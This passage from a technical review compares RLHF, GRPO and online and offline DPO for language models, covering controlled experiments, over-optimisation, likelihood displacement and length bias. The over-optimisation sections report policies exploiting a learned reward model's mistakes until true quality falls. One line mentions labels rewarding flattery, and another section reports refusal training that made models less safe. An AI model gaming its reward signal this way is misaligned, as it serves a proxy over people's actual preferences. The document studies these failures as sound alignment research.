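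Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared GRPO with offline and online DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and scored the answers with a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B. GRPO trained on the scores directly, while DPO trained on preference pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Offline DPO used answers that the starting model wrote before training, and online DPO used new answers at every step.

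| Training | AlpacaEval 2, judged by an older GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Both benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's. GRPO beat offline DPO by 22 points on one and 16 on the other, far more than PPO's lead in Ivison's study. The same reward model guided all the runs, so a better source of scores does not explain GRPO's lead. Online DPO beat offline DPO by a similar amount, which suggests that the gain came from training on answers generated during training.

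Neither GRPO nor online DPO was clearly better. Online DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO led by 4 on Arena-Hard, and both gaps are larger than the reported margins of error. On competition-style maths problems, where a program checked the answers, both scored about 58% and offline DPO scored 54%. So a form of DPO can match a modern reinforcement learning algorithm, but in this study it needed a reward model and a steady supply of new answers to do so.

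Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented many algorithms in one codebase and used them to train Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K. The abstract reports that reinforcement learning was the best method at 1.5 billion parameters. At that size, the model trained with SGRPO, a variant of GRPO, solved 58.0% of the test problems, compared with 54.4% for ordinary imitation of correct solutions and 49.1% for DPO. But the other two GRPO variants in the study scored below DPO, at 39.6% and 5.2%, though Li took these scores from an early point in training and regards the second as a failed run. With the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than SGRPO, 34.0% to 32.5%.

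Li also found that the ranking of methods changed with model size. Imitation beat DPO at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but lost to it by 7 points at 7 billion, so results from small models may not carry over to large ones. We can't tell from this whether reinforcement learning beats DPO at larger sizes, because Li ran no reinforcement learning above 1.5 billion parameters.

Changing the DPO loss made little difference. Li trained 20 versions, including IPO, five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. But SimPO, which drops the reference policy and averages log-probability over an answer's length, did best of all at 7 billion parameters.

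The differences between methods were also smaller outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five main methods were up to 19 points apart on GSM8K, but within about half a point of each other on harder maths and on general reasoning tests. These results all come from maths problems with definite answers. The GRPO runs also had no KL penalty, so they were not set up to optimise the RLHF objective.

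### What else differed between the runs

The sizes of these gaps depend heavily on how much work each team put into each method. Xu's team more than doubled PPO's score on introductory coding problems by changing three settings, but for DPO they mostly varied the training data. In Rafailov's study, DPO won with almost no tuning, which is an advantage for a developer who can do only a few trial runs. Comparing the best each method can do would require tuning both equally thoroughly, and teams seldom have equal experience with the method they are promoting and the baseline.

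Comparing the methods at a single setting also doesn't show why one policy wins. It may have found better answers at the same distance from the reference policy, or its settings may have let it move further away. In theory, RLHF and DPO agree when they share the same β, but β has very different practical effects in the two training procedures, so developers tune it separately. A win rate or a benchmark average can't distinguish the two explanations, but a plot of reward against KL divergence can, as in Rafailov's film-review test.

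Most of the judges were language models or reward models. Rafailov's summarisation test also used human judges, but its main win rates came from GPT-4. A judge that consistently prefers some feature, such as length, will favour whichever method produces more of it. Benchmarks with right answers avoid this problem but don't measure how well a model satisfies human preferences. A model can get better at maths without giving answers closer to what the people who chose between answers wanted. In Ivison's Arena runs, training on people's choices lowered the model's scores on the safety benchmarks.

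Even when both methods train on the same data, PPO uses more resources. It generates and scores new text throughout training, which is slow, and it needs several networks in memory. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another method that trains against a reward model, concedes that beating DPO is not a like-for-like result, because DPO has no explicit reward model. For a fair test, it recommends comparing such methods with PPO, using the same reward model, prompts and amount of generated text. By that standard, Ivison's main experiment is a fair comparison of what each method gets out of a fixed set of labels. The runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model are less even, since PPO then learns from a network five times the size of the policy and DPO does not.

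Random variation also matters when the gaps are this small. Li repeated DPO training on a 3-billion-parameter model with a different random seed, and GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 2 points across the two runs. At first, runs with different seeds came out identical because a bug made the training code ignore the seed when shuffling the data, and Li warns that other studies may have the same bug. PPO's overall lead in Ivison's study is more reliable than a single-run result because it appears on all five datasets and is statistically significant, but many of the differences on individual benchmarks could be noise.

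Even a perfectly tuned and repeated comparison of standard PPO with standard DPO would not show what caused any gap in results, because the two methods would still differ in the source of the scores, the training answers and the update rule.

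## Controlled experiments: whether the reward model or the fresh answers make the difference

Researchers can use online DPO to separate these differences. It uses the same loss as DPO on fixed pairs, so if it performs better, the improvement must come from the fresh answers or the judge, not the update rule.

Some teams sample fresh answers at every training step. Others train in rounds and sample a new batch before each round, which people usually call iterative DPO. Sampling only once, before training starts, takes the least compute.

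### A lead without new human judgments

Swamy and colleagues ran the version of this experiment that needs the fewest resources. They trained open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 pairs of summaries. They trained one set of models with ordinary DPO on those pairs. For the other set, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same supervised model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO. Both sets used the same DPO settings and number of training steps, and the team repeated each run with three random seeds.

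The online models won with GPT-4o as the judge, and their lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the team used less of the human data. Training on fresh summaries also improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO, more than a second pass over the original pairs did. To check whether the online models were only exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, the team also calculated how well each policy fitted the human choices while staying near the reference policy, and online DPO still did better.

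This is puzzling because nobody supplied new human judgments. All of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the original pairs, and by the data processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. The inequality doesn't determine how well a training algorithm will use that information, though, so a difference in how well the methods use it could explain the result.

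Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found the same lead for online training on four datasets. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, and the online runs sampled fresh answers at every step. In place of human raters, an 11-billion-parameter model relabelled all the original pairs and judged the final policies. The team fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the relabelled pairs and used it to label the fresh answers. The policies also had 770 million parameters.

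They also plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. At the same divergence, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on every dataset. They tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Which answers help

Online training might work better simply because the policy trains on a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang's team saved every labelled pair from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Replaying the pairs in their original order would repeat the online run, so the team shuffled them. The shuffled dataset had the same answers and labels, but an early training step could now use answers from a much later policy.

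Most of the advantage disappeared, and on most of the datasets the policy did little better than one trained on the original pairs. The labels were identical, so the reward model can't explain the difference. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers didn't have to come from exactly the current policy, but they did have to come from one close to it.

With data from Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled run came close to the online one. Shuffling also did little harm when the team dropped IPO and simply trained the policy to imitate the winner of each pair. With larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank on two of the three datasets tested. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank too, but more slowly. The order of the answers may therefore matter less for larger models, although even the largest policy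 tested is small by current standards.

Better answers didn't help either. The team had the 11-billion-parameter judge label pairs of answers from the final policy of an online run, which had a very high win rate. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. Bad labels can't be the reason, because the same judge also decided which answers were good in the final test. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

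A likely explanation is that if the policy almost never generates either answer, training can greatly change the ratio of their probabilities with little effect on what the policy generates.

### Four explanations that Swamy's team doubt

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for their result. The first is that fresh answers are valuable in themselves. They doubt this on theoretical grounds, because the labels contain no new information about people and one could in principle calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling any answers. But that calculation is infeasible for a real language model, so sampling could still be valuable in practice.

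Another possibility is that ordinary DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy. The team reply that adding a KL penalty to DPO, as Song and colleagues did, doesn't close the whole gap, and that SimPO does well without a reference policy. They also point out that both sets of models in their experiment used the same regularisation. This point is weaker than it looks, because the online pairs came from the reference policy itself, while the original pairs came from various other models. The same loss can restrain a policy more effectively when the pairs contain answers the policy is likely to give.

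Another possibility is that extra pairs make a good policy easier to find even if they are redundant, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, the team added fresh summaries of posts from another part of the dataset, which nearly tripled the number of pairs. The win rate hardly changed, so adding still more redundant pairs doesn't help much, but the test can't show whether the earlier redundant pairs helped.

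They also asked whether reward models have an advantage only because they make better use of varied data. This is true of some tasks. A reward model for routes through a maze only needs to learn that people prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. For summaries, the team replaced the varied human data with a narrow dataset, in which the supervised model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online training still improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO, which should not have happened if the advantage depended on varied data.

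However, one result from the same experiment supports the value of fresh answers. When online DPO started from the supervised model, it lost its lead and only matched ordinary DPO. Both methods were now training on the supervised model's own summaries, so we would expect the lead to disappear if it had come from training on the policy's own answers. The result isn't conclusive, because ordinary DPO had GPT-4o's actual labels here and online DPO had only a reward model's imitation of them. The improvement from the extra round is also hard to interpret, because this experiment lacked a control that the team used in others, a second pass of ordinary DPO.

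### Two kinds of learned judge

DPO also trains an implicit reward that can rank any two answers. The fifth explanation is that an ordinary reward model ranks unfamiliar answers more accurately than this implicit reward does.

Swamy's team trace this idea to two papers from 2024. Tajwar and colleagues argued that online training has an advantage when the reward model gives its highest scores to answers unlike those in the preference data. Online training can move towards such answers and sample them, while offline training has no pairs that contain them. Tang and colleagues note that Tajwar's team found no clear gain from online training when the highest scores went to answers like those in the data. Lin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well to new kinds of data than an ordinary reward model does.

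Swamy and colleagues compared three judges built from the same starting model and trained on the same pairs: an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and the policy's log-probability without a reference policy. On unseen pairs from the same dataset, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least. The team then used each judge for best-of-N selection, and as N grew, the quality of the selected answers followed the same order.

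So DPO's implicit reward model was already worse than a separately trained one on familiar kinds of answers. Better generalisation therefore doesn't explain much, because the separate model also does better on familiar data.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found a similar difference on the Anthropic dialogues. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, so they knew the true preference probabilities. An ordinary reward model predicted these probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. It was also better at picking the best and worst answers from sets of 2 to 16 new ones.

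These comparisons are less even than they appear, because both teams list a learning rate for the ordinary reward model that is ten times the rate for DPO. Swamy's team chose a low rate because DPO performed much better with it, but the rate that produces the best policy may not produce the most accurate scores.

Zhang's team ran another test, this time with equal learning rates, that may help explain the difference. They assigned the labels at random, so there was nothing to learn except noise. After three passes over the data, DPO had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the ordinary reward model still did no better than chance. The team attribute this to the output layer, which has about 2,000 weights in the reward model and about 103 million in the policy. The reward model's output layer produces one number per answer, while the policy's produces a probability for every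 possible token at each position.

The number of those weights doesn't settle the question, because both judges have over a billion more in the layers below. Three passes also show only that a reward model memorises noise more slowly, not that it can't memorise it. Being slower may still be enough to matter, because real preference labels are noisy, developers often train for only one pass, and a judge that learns less of the noise in that time will be more accurate.

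A policy that classifies pairs more accurately doesn't necessarily write better answers, though. In Tang's experiments, offline policies could classify 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly by the end of training. The online policies classified less than half of them correctly, yet wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy was only weakly related to win rate. Offline training reuses the same pairs, while online training uses new ones as the policy changes, so an online policy never has to fit a fixed set. Training a DPO policy to classify its own training pairs more accurately may therefore do little to improve its answers.

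### Learning to judge before learning to write

Swamy and colleagues keep the explanation that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. If networks also learn simple rules from fewer examples, a reward model will tend to learn a fairly simple rule that fits the human choices. Reinforcement learning, or online DPO, then looks for a policy that scores well under that rule. Together, the two stages search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while ordinary DPO searches all policies.

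A toy example shows how much this can help. Suppose every answer is a string of ten letters, each A or B, and people prefer answers with a particular letter in a particular position. There are 1,024 possible answers but only 20 possible rules. If people never make mistakes, someone who knows that the rule is one of those 20 can find it with five well-chosen comparisons, and then knows how to write a good answer. Someone who allows for any ranking of the 1,024 answers learns about at most ten of them from five comparisons.

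The team prove that ordinary DPO without a reference policy would do just as well if its search were limited to the same small set of policies, provided the language model can represent the policies required. But they know of no practical way to limit the search to that set without fitting a reward model first. Shi's result on sparse rewards is a version of the same idea.

The team offer three pieces of evidence. In best-of-N tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries isn't very demanding. The other two pieces of evidence come from tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing, so online training shouldn't help.

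In one experiment, the summaries were only two words long. A round of online DPO after ordinary DPO raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, the team replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. A judge needs the person's summary to compute this score exactly, and if it had that summary, it could simply copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

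Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. There are few sensible two-word summaries of a post, so the fixed pairs may already include most of what the policy would write. For the ROUGE-L test, the supervised model wrote the pairs, so ordinary DPO was again training on answers close to the policy's own. The reward model also had to predict what the person had written, so its labels may have been too poor to help.

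Three results would be strong evidence against this explanation. The first is a large, repeatable lead for online training on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. The second is a lead that persists however many human comparisons ordinary DPO has, because with enough of them the policy could learn everything directly. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points doesn't refute the explanation, since 93,000 pairs may be far too few. The third is a gap that remains even if someone finds a way to restrict ordinary DPO to policies that suit a simple judge. Swamy's team claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

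### Giving the reward model's probabilities to DPO

If the reward model is what matters, ordinary DPO should improve when it gets the reward model's opinion of the fixed pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call DP3O, a form of preference distillation, which means training one model on another's predictions. They first fit a reward model to the pairs and record $\hat p$, the probability it gives to the labelled winner being better. They then train the policy with the loss

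$$\mathcal{L} = -\,t\log p_\theta \;-\; (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta), \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the same choice, and α sets how much weight the original label gets. At α = 1 this is ordinary DPO.

Suppose the reward model gives the labelled winner a 70% probability of being preferred. At α = 0.5, the target $t$ is 0.85 and the gap between the implicit rewards settles at 1.73. At α = 0, the target is 0.7 and the gap settles at 0.85. Because the gap stays finite in both cases, distillation also deals with the problem of unanimous labels, as Fisch and colleagues' earlier method does.

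Zhang's team compared DP3O with iterative DPO, using policies with 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO had three rounds of training and eight fresh answers per prompt. Each reported win rate is the average of the win rates against the starting model's answers and against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Training answers | Where the labels came from | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The dataset (ordinary DPO) | 63.3% |
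| Fixed | The dataset and a reward model's probabilities (DP3O) | 68.0% |
| Fresh | DPO's implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Fresh | A reward model's choices (iterative DPO) | 72.7% |
| Fresh | A reward model's probabilities | 74.3% |

Better scoring of the answers clearly improves results. On fresh answers, replacing the implicit reward with a reward model added 5.9 points. On fixed answers, using the reward model's probabilities raised ordinary DPO's score by 4.7 points.

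Fresh answers also helped, adding 3.5 points even with the weaker judge and 6.3 points when both runs used the reward model's probabilities. Zhang's team describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which overstates its performance because it was 4.7 points behind, though it took 42% less training time. These results come from a single dataset with about 4,700 training prompts and have no error bars, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

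In a larger test on AlpacaEval 2, DP3O had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.6% with Mistral 7B, against 15.1% for DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the figures were 19.3% and 18.2%. The team took DPO's results from an earlier paper rather than rerunning DPO, so some of these small differences may come from how each team trained its models.

Fresh answers can also do harm if the reward model judging them is bad. The team flipped some of the labels in the training data and trained everything again. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO's average win rate was 54.4%, ahead of ordinary DPO's 49.1% but behind DP3O's 59.6%. With 45% flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate was still 37.6%, while iterative DPO's fell to 11.3%. Iterative DPO got worse with every round because a reward model that had learned mostly noise was choosing the preferred answers used to train the policy.

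### Do fresh answers have value of their own?

Swamy's team argue that fresh answers from the policy add no information about people's preferences, because the reward model that scores them was trained on the old pairs. Tang's team conclude that training on the policy's own answers is fundamental. Zhang's team accept that fresh answers probably help but attribute much of the gap between RLHF and DPO to the reward model.

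The evidence suggests that fresh answers make some of the difference. In Tang's shuffling experiment, most of the online advantage disappeared even though the judge's labels stayed the same. Zhang found a gain from fresh answers with either judge. In Swamy's own experiments, the lead over ordinary DPO disappeared when ordinary DPO also trained on the starting model's answers.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. Fresh answers can't add information about people's preferences, but they do reveal the policy's current mistakes, to the extent that the judge can detect them. In the earlier example where people compared only B and C, DPO could produce a policy that gives A nine times out of ten. Most of that policy's fresh answers would then be A. If the judge rated A poorly, training on those ratings could make A less likely, whereas the fixed pairs don't include A at all. If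 the judge overrated A, fresh answers would make the policy worse, as they did with Zhang's noisiest labels.

Swamy's explanation can still be right about why the judge is good. A reward model may be easier to learn than a policy, and the policy may still need to train on its own answers to benefit from it. In Tang's experiments, even labels from the judge that defined success helped little when the answers were very different from the policy's own.

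Collecting new judgments on fresh answers removes the puzzle, because the policy then gets new information about what people want. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) studied which fresh answers are worth labelling, using a separate reward model in place of human labellers. Their method mixes ordinary pairs from the current policy with pairs from versions of it pushed away from and pulled back towards the reference policy, similar to the sampling Shi's team analysed. In iterative DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, this cut the cost of labelling and computation by over 40%, and the policy earned higher rewards while staying closer to the reference policy.

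## Controlled experiments: what goes wrong as training continues

Most of the comparisons so far used models from the end of training. Tests at several points during a run show that a policy can improve for a while and then get worse, even though its reward keeps rising or its loss keeps falling. A developer who watches only the reward or loss won't notice the decline.

### Over-optimisation in RLHF

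A reward model approximates people's judgment imperfectly. A policy trained against it tends at first to produce answers that people also rate highly, and later ones that only the reward model scores highly. To see when the change happens, a team would need fresh human judgments at many points in many runs, which would be very expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labelling by using a large reward model instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, and scored the policy's answers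 with the gold model.

The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. The team measured distance, $d$, as the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that the team estimated from the results. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is 2.7 times as far. By then the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak, and the policy has lost everything it gained. Best-of-N selection also produced a rise and fall, with the slightly different formula $d(a - bd)$.

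With larger reward models, the gold score peaked later and higher. The constant $a$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, but $b$ shrank as they grew. With $a$ at 1, for example, cutting $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raise the highest gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than a smaller one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

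Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If its score were the true score plus some well-behaved noise, training a policy to maximise it would still raise the true score, though by less than the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its rules of thumb stop working.

Most of the runs had no KL penalty. When the team added one, the policy stopped closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance from that point was no better. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, though the team warn that this result may depend on their PPO settings. This finding fits the earlier theory, in which the penalty limits how far the policy moves without making the reward model more accurate.

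Collecting new labels as the policy changes should help more. If a team splits the same distance into $k$ rounds and refits the reward model before each one, the formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $d = 2.7$, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30. This extrapolation assumes that the constants stay the same in each round and that the distances from each round sum to $d$.

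The gold model also has the same architecture as the small models, so they may share some of its errors. Because its scores count as the truth, the experiment can't capture cases where people's labels differ from what they want, such as when they reward flattery.

Newer models show the same problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. Their proposed law relates performance to both the KL divergence and the amount of preference data, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It held with noisy labels and with two ways of optimising against the reward model, best-of-N and reweighting the policy towards high-scoring answers.

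### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. At each size, they tried seven values of β with three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between two answers once it reaches a set margin. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

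As the policies moved away from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. The runs that moved furthest had their highest win rates after a quarter of the data, about 23,000 pairs, and got worse after that. No run went through the data more than once, so the decline began before any policy had seen a pair twice. The team tested each run at only a few points, so the exact timing of the peak is uncertain.

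The smallest model moved much further than the others at the same settings and over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This gives some support to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that a finite target for the gap restrains the policy better than DPO's loss does.

Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single result because it appeared with all three losses and again when the team trained a Gemma 2 model on the Anthropic dialogues using DPO and SLiC.

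Rafailov and colleagues also found that the formula Gao's team found for reinforcement learning fitted DPO's win rates well. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape Gao's team found for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. The fit therefore confirms that DPO's quality rises and falls in a similar way, but gives little evidence about whether the cause is the same.

In RLHF, training exploits the reward model's mistakes only after the policy samples answers that score too high. DPO can go wrong without this sampling, because if its implicit reward for an unfamiliar answer is too high, the policy already gives that answer too often. The fixed preference pairs don't directly correct this.

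The team demonstrated this with a small network that chose among three actions at each of several steps. After some supervised training, the network learned from a single comparison between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a large share of the probability to sequences that appeared in neither the comparison nor the supervised examples. DPO's results varied a lot between runs, as we would expect if many policies fit the data equally well.

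A small β can make such errors more harmful. As β shrinks, a token's ideal value depends more on the highest reward among the answers that might follow it. Suppose 1% of the answers that follow a certain token have a mistaken reward of 2 and the rest have a reward of 0. By the formula given earlier, the token's value is 0.06 when β is 1 and 1.54 when β is 0.1. The team suggest that this effect explains some of DPO's behaviour. But RLHF's best policy follows the same formula, so a small β should also make RLHF more sensitive to errors in its reward model.

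A developer can't easily tell from the training statistics when to stop. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Tang and colleagues had found a similarly weak relation for accuracy. The safest check is to have people, or a judge not used in training, compare answers from several points in the run.

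### Likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO can also make preferred answers less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives both answers in a pair a log-probability of −10, and training takes the preferred answer to −12 and the rejected one to −20. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are now −0.2 and −1.0. The DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371, even though the policy is 7.4 times less likely to give the preferred answer.

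*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability must go to other answers. The two answers in the example started with a combined probability of only 0.009%, so losing it would hardly matter by itself. The danger is that training also makes many similar answers less likely and worse answers replace them.

The probability of the preferred answers can fall while the policy improves. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often train the reference policy to imitate these answers before they start DPO. If it imitates them well, their average log-probability must fall when the policy moves anywhere else. Suppose the reference policy gives two good answers equally often, and DPO learns to give the better one 80% of the time. The log-probability of the better answer rises by 0.47 and that of the other falls by 0.92,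 so the average falls by 0.22, although the policy has improved. In the team's experiments, win rates at first rose as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only when the decline in probability went further.

What the policy outputs instead matters more. Razin and colleagues studied this in a very simple setting, where the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the last column lists some of the words that gained the most probability.

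| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Preferred word's probability, at the start and at its lowest | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99, 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | "Sure" with a space before it, "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65, 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85, 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, "Yes" |

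The result in the first row is harmless, since the model still outputs "yes". In the other three rows, training the model to prefer one word over a similar one made it more likely to output a word with the opposite meaning.

This happens because of how DPO changes the network's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes before choosing a token. Each possible token has its own weights on those numbers, and DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, most of their shared meaning cancels out, and the remaining direction may be unexpected.

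Suppose one number in the hidden state measures agreement, with a weight of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for the more emphatic "Never". The weight for "No" is 1 higher than the weight for "Never", so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state towards agreement. If the model starts by saying "Yes" 10% of the time, "No" 80% and "Never" 10%, moving the state by one unit changes these to 47%, 51% and 2%. The loss has fallen because "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but "No" has become less likely overall and "Yes" much more likely.

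### Refusal training that made models less safe

Razin and colleagues then tested whether this could undo safety training. They had two models that already refused many unsafe requests, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, each write two answers to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and the team always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. If both answers were the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one.

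After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, with no competing incentive to be helpful.

The problem came mainly from pairs in which both answers were of the same kind. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another that differed only slightly. The models had written these answers themselves just before training, so using answers from the starting model doesn't prevent the problem.

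Razin's team developed a score to predict which pairs will cause displacement. If $\mathbf{s}_w$ is the sum of the hidden states that the network computes while reading the preferred answer, and $\mathbf{s}_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \mathbf{s}_w\cdot\mathbf{s}_l - \lVert\mathbf{s}_w\rVert^2$$

A high CHES score means the network represents the two answers similarly. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the team tested the score directly. They divided preference data into groups of 512 pairs by CHES score and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

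Pal and colleagues had also studied this decline earlier in 2024, and suggested that it came from pairs with nearly identical wording. In Razin's tests, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the decline. The network can represent two refusals very similarly even when their wording is quite different.

The team tried three remedies in the refusal experiment:

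- Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length, prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.
- Adding a term to the loss that trains the policy to imitate the preferred answers, as Pal and colleagues among others had proposed, also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
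- Replacing the pairs with human-labelled answers from a wide range of models avoided displacement altogether.

The success of filtering suggests that a few clearly different pairs can be more useful than many similar ones. But refusal is an unusually clear-cut goal. For ordinary requests, a developer may need to teach the model fine distinctions between two good answers, and this kind of filter would remove many of the pairs that show them. Razin's team accept that displacement is probably often harmless in general training, since DPO has improved many models.

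### Can RLHF displace good answers too?

Razin's team found displacement when training with both DPO and IPO. They did not test RLHF, but its gradient suggests that it can cause displacement too. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same kind of network, so making a bad answer less likely can also make a good answer that resembles it less likely. In the three-word example, an update based on a single sampled "Never" would make "Yes" more likely, just as DPO did.

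RLHF differs in that it also samples "Yes". Suppose the reward model scores "No" at 1, "Never" at 0 and "Yes" at −1. At the start of training, the expected gradient contribution from "Never" moves the hidden state 0.08 towards agreement, but those from "Yes" and "No" move it 0.32 and 0.02 away. Overall, the state moves away from agreement, and "No" becomes more likely.

This correction depends on the policy producing the bad answer often enough to appear in the samples, and on the reward model giving it a low score. RLHF can also make a preferred answer less likely simply because a better one gains probability. But with an accurate reward model and small enough steps, it shouldn't keep moving probability to answers that score worse. Online DPO should get some of the same protection.

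### How much of RLHF's improvement is length?

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes because they contain more useful information. A reward model can learn this preference as a general rule and score long answers too highly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks: answering general questions (WebGPT), answering technical questions (Stack), and conversation (RLCD).

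To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained models with DPO on the same tasks. Lengths in this table are average token counts.

| Task | Starting length | After PPO | After DPO | Share of PPO's reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 164 | 2% |
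| Stack | 203 | 257 | 248 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 68 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and only 2% of it remained when answers of similar length were compared. The 2% figure is unreliable because PPO's answers were so much longer than the starting model's that few could be matched by length. When the team tripled the KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

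DPO lengthened answers less than PPO did on all three tasks. But the team did not match the two methods for KL divergence or quality, so DPO may have produced shorter answers only because it changed the policy less.

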